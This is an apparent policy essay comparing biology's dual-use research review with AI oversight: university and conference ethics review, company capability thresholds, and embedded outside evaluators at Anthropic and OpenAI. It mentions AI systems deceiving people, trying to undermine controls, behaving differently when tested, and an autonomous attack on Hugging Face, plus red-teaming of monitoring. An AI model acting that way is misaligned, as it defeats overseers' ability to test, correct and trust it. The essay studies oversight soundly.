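DURC review took place mainly at the planning stage, when reviewers of a large AI model would know least about it. They could learn much more during training, because developers save partly trained versions, called checkpoints, and can test each one. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested, among other things, whether the model could work for long periods on its own, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

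Many outside tests have still taken place shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack that year by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research evaluates models and wants to place staff inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But a test just before release can't prevent harm that a model does earlier.

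Reviewers can also examine a company at set times, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally. This is closer to the periodic inspections under the select agent regulations than to DURC review.

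Papers need separate treatment because a paper may describe a method that works on many models. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers and found that they mostly considered misuse when choosing an idea or writing up the results. Researchers don't yet know how well an idea will work when they choose it, and they want to publish by the time they write it up.

### Stanford's condition on grants

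Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is the closest AI equivalent to DURC review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers who applied to one of the university's main AI funding programmes attached a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The programme first selected proposals on merit. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy then read the selected proposals and could send the researchers questions and suggestions. The programme released no money until this process was complete.

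Universities complained in 2013 that they would waste time reviewing DURC proposals that nobody went on to fund. The order of Stanford's process avoided this problem, because its panel never saw such proposals.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on every large proposal and on 29% of the smaller "seed" grants, or about 10 of 35. Dual use was among the issues it raised most often. Afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

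These figures are more useful than a count of flagged projects because they suggest how often review changed the research. But they come from the people who created the review and rely on what researchers reported. Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to praise the review, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme. The panel also considered harm to minorities and unrepresentative data, so the 58% may have little to do with misuse. Nobody seems to have checked whether the panel missed anything in the proposals it passed without comment.

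The panel could recommend against a project, but the funding programme kept the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues tied review to funding because researchers often seek it, while most AI research at Stanford went ahead without review by the board that protects human participants. Tying review to funding works less well for cheap projects, since a team that already has computers may not need the grant.

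### Ethics flags at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, which can review papers regardless of who funded the research. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the biggest, required authors to include a statement on the possible good and bad consequences of their work. Technical reviewers could also send worrying papers to ethics experts. The rules were confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out that NeurIPS said on one official page that no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact statement, but warned on another that ethical considerations could lead to rejection.

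Ethics reviewers considered 13 papers that year, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist because authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. In 2021 the conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

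In 2021 NeurIPS gave some papers to two committees that worked independently, an experiment that seems to have no equivalent in biology. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many papers both committees missed, using the arithmetic ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The first committee flagged three of the second committee's 22 papers, or about 14%. If every flag was right, and the first committee caught the same share of all the papers that deserved a flag, then about 170 papers deserved one, and its 23 flags missed nearly 150 of them. Three shared papers are too few for a precise estimate. The real number would be lower if some flags were mistakes, and higher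 if both committees tended to notice the same obvious cases. Still, either committee alone was clearly a poor filter. DURC committees could have run this test on a few dozen projects, without auditing thousands of unflagged ones.

Another leading conference, ICLR, publishes all its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can see what authors do after their paper is flagged. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) counted 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a great deal in those years. The flags covered six kinds of concern, including discrimination and privacy, so only some were about misuse.

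The researchers then traced 446 flagged papers that authors had resubmitted after withdrawing them from ICLR or having them rejected there. The authors changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of these papers and mainly changed the wording in 153. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76, or 17%, for example by removing personal identifiers or adding safety tests. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

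Flags may have more effect than this suggests. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of a flag, and Nishi and colleagues could not count those cases. They also did not follow the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had the most reason to cooperate. Stanford's 58% is much higher than the 17%, but researchers reported it about themselves, while outsiders found the 17% in the papers. Timing probably explains part of the gap too, since Stanford's researchers had not yet done the work.

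Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics check before the experiments are complete, and want authors to disclose previous flags in confidence when they resubmit. Disclosure would stop authors from trying one conference after another until reviewers at one of them miss the problem. It would not affect someone who skips conferences and posts the paper online.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

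Frontier developers have mostly relied on safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. Each company writes its own framework and commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Enough companies now have such policies that METR publishes an overview of what they have in common.

A threshold lets reviewers measure some of what DURC review required them to predict, but someone still has to interpret the results. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than people could manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

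Uncertainty in the measurements helps explain the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. If a framework set its threshold at exactly double, the best estimate would be at the threshold, and a company could defend saying either that it had crossed it or that it had not. Officials in biology had much the same problem when they argued about what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

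Companies also have a strong reason to choose the convenient answer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that developers in a hurry to release a model find excuses for why a result should not count. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would adopt strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending. In biology, NIAID judged projects it had chosen to fund. A company that sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them has the same conflict of interest, with far more money at stake.

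It is unclear whether an auditor could take over the job. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standard, structured claims about safety that an outsider could prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Some other dangers are easier to measure. For example, to find out whether a model can break into a computer, testers can set up a computer and let the model try.

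### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun receiving such access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it can't veto what METR publishes.

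METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace shows what deep access can provide. Over 11 weeks between August and October, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys and data on computing and unreleased models. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR had previously worked on formally worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they had few secrets to reveal. With better access, evaluators can learn more, but the company has more to redact, so readers may get a sounder conclusion that they are less able to check.

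Evaluators do find problems that companies have missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI's own programme began in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another test of the company's monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks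 this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. But the team can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

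The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn less about these models than about others, even though inside access matters most for them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

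NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the programme was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

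### Five questions from biology

DURC review had trouble with missed cases, scope, burden, independence and people who could avoid it. The AI designs do better on some of these than on others:

| Design | Can anyone discover missed cases? | Does the scope keep up? | Is the burden tolerable? | Is the reviewer independent? | Can the reviewed party opt out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DURC review | Hardly | Not while it used the 15 agents | Usually | Partly | Yes, by taking no federal money |
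| Stanford's review | Nobody seems to have tried | Yes, within one funding programme | Yes, according to researchers | Partly, as colleagues do it | Yes, by finding other money |
| Conference ethics review | Yes, with two committees | Only if a reviewer notices | Probably | Mostly | Yes, by publishing elsewhere |
| Company thresholds | Only if the company looks, or lets others look | For the abilities it tests | For a large company | No | Partly, by changing the thresholds |
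| Outside evaluators | Yes, where they have access | Each agreement sets it | For a large company | Partly | Yes, by ending the agreement |

Thresholds have a clear advantage over a list of microbes because a dangerous ability counts however the developer achieved it, but the tests need regular updating. The burden also falls mostly on companies that can afford it, since few students or small laboratories will have to host six evaluators.

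Independence is harder to fix. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's conclusion goes too far, because METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) also expected the company to revise its public risk report. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, whose access a bank can't withdraw.

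Some of the rules on conflicts are good. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that both companies choose who reviews them. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if they hope to be invited back. In these arrangements the conflict of interest lies with the developer, rather than with the funding agency as it did in biology.

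The problem of developers opting out of review is also only partly solved. Both companies have pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the pledge isn't legally binding. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't stop them from writing lenient ones.

Putting outsiders inside companies also creates problems that DURC review didn't have. Reuters reports that the companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would have employees watch the evaluators, which might discourage other staff from speaking frankly. Another would bar evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Few people are qualified to do this work, so that rule would make evaluators harder to find. It would also make companies harder to compare.

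Redactions have already caused a dispute between Anthropic and the British Parliament. On November 27, 2026, a House of Commons committee asked the company for the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic's research pace. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This seems a reasonable compromise, since lawmakers can judge evidence without publishing it. P3CO reviewers also kept their reasons from the public, but they at least worked for the government.

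Evaluators also give thieves a new target. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security. A company that admits several evaluators has to trust the security of each one.

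Finally, a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, which Apollo Research gives as another reason to distrust tests of the finished model alone. Biologists measuring how well a virus spreads don't have this problem, because a virus can't detect a test. AI evaluators can partly get around the problem by examining records of how a model behaved in training and in ordinary work, which is a good argument for giving them access inside the company.

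### One paper under two kinds of review

Suppose a university team has found a cheap way to make AI models better at hacking and has written a paper explaining how to do it. On a test of 100 hacking tasks, a popular downloadable model completes 20 before the team applies its method and 60 afterward. Applying the method costs a few hundred dollars.

Suppose also that the university follows DURC-style rules adapted for AI, with a description of harm in place of the list of agents. Review starts with the grant proposal. If the team proposed to improve models' hacking skills, the lead researcher should refer the project to the committee. If the proposal was about training models cheaply for technical work in general, hacking might not occur to anyone. The researcher would then have to come back for review when the score reached 60, if the rules covered unexpected effects as the 2012 policy did.

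The committee would probably decide that the work was of concern, because anyone could misuse it directly by downloading the model, applying the method and attacking computers. The committee and the funder could then agree on a plan. The team might report that such an improvement is possible but withhold the method, warn the companies whose models it works on, and give software makers time to use the improved model to find and fix flaws in their products. All this might take months, and a team elsewhere with no federal grant could publish the same method in the meantime. It would also depend on the researcher's willingness to refer the project.

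Under threshold-based review, the company that made the model tested it before release. Its framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 50 tasks. The model completed 20, so the company followed its own rules when it published the weights. The framework covers only the company's models, so it doesn't apply to the university team when the team posts its paper. The company can repeat the test and confirm that its model can now complete 60 tasks, but thousands of people already have copies.

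A more careful company would have had its testers try to improve the model, as an attacker would, before deciding whether it was safe to publish. Suppose they got it to 35. The company would still have released it, because nobody had thought of the university's method. A threshold of 30 would have prevented the release, but it would also have treated many harmless models as dangerous, and the company would again have had to predict what other people might invent.

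If the company had kept the weights to itself, it could refuse to let customers modify the model in this way and could add safeguards to any version that scored above 50. If its own staff had discovered the method, outside evaluators might have learned of it too. But the framework might still have no rule about publishing the method, and the company's main reason for keeping it secret might be commercial.

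So DURC-style review handles this paper better than threshold-based review does, even though thresholds were designed for AI. DURC review was meant for dangerous information, and the danger here comes from a method that works on models other people have already released. The committee lacks a good way to judge how dangerous the method is. It could borrow one from the companies by asking the team to run a standard hacking test on isolated computers, with and without the method. If the score rose from 20 to 60, the committee would have firm evidence to discuss. If it rose only to 22, the committee would clear most papers in a day.

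Pannu and colleagues report that more than 100 people, many of them academics who develop biological AI models, have signed a voluntary commitment to test for safety and security problems before release. University researchers might therefore also accept a similar test for hacking, particularly if someone else supplied it. The test still would not stop a team elsewhere from posting the method online on the day it first worked.
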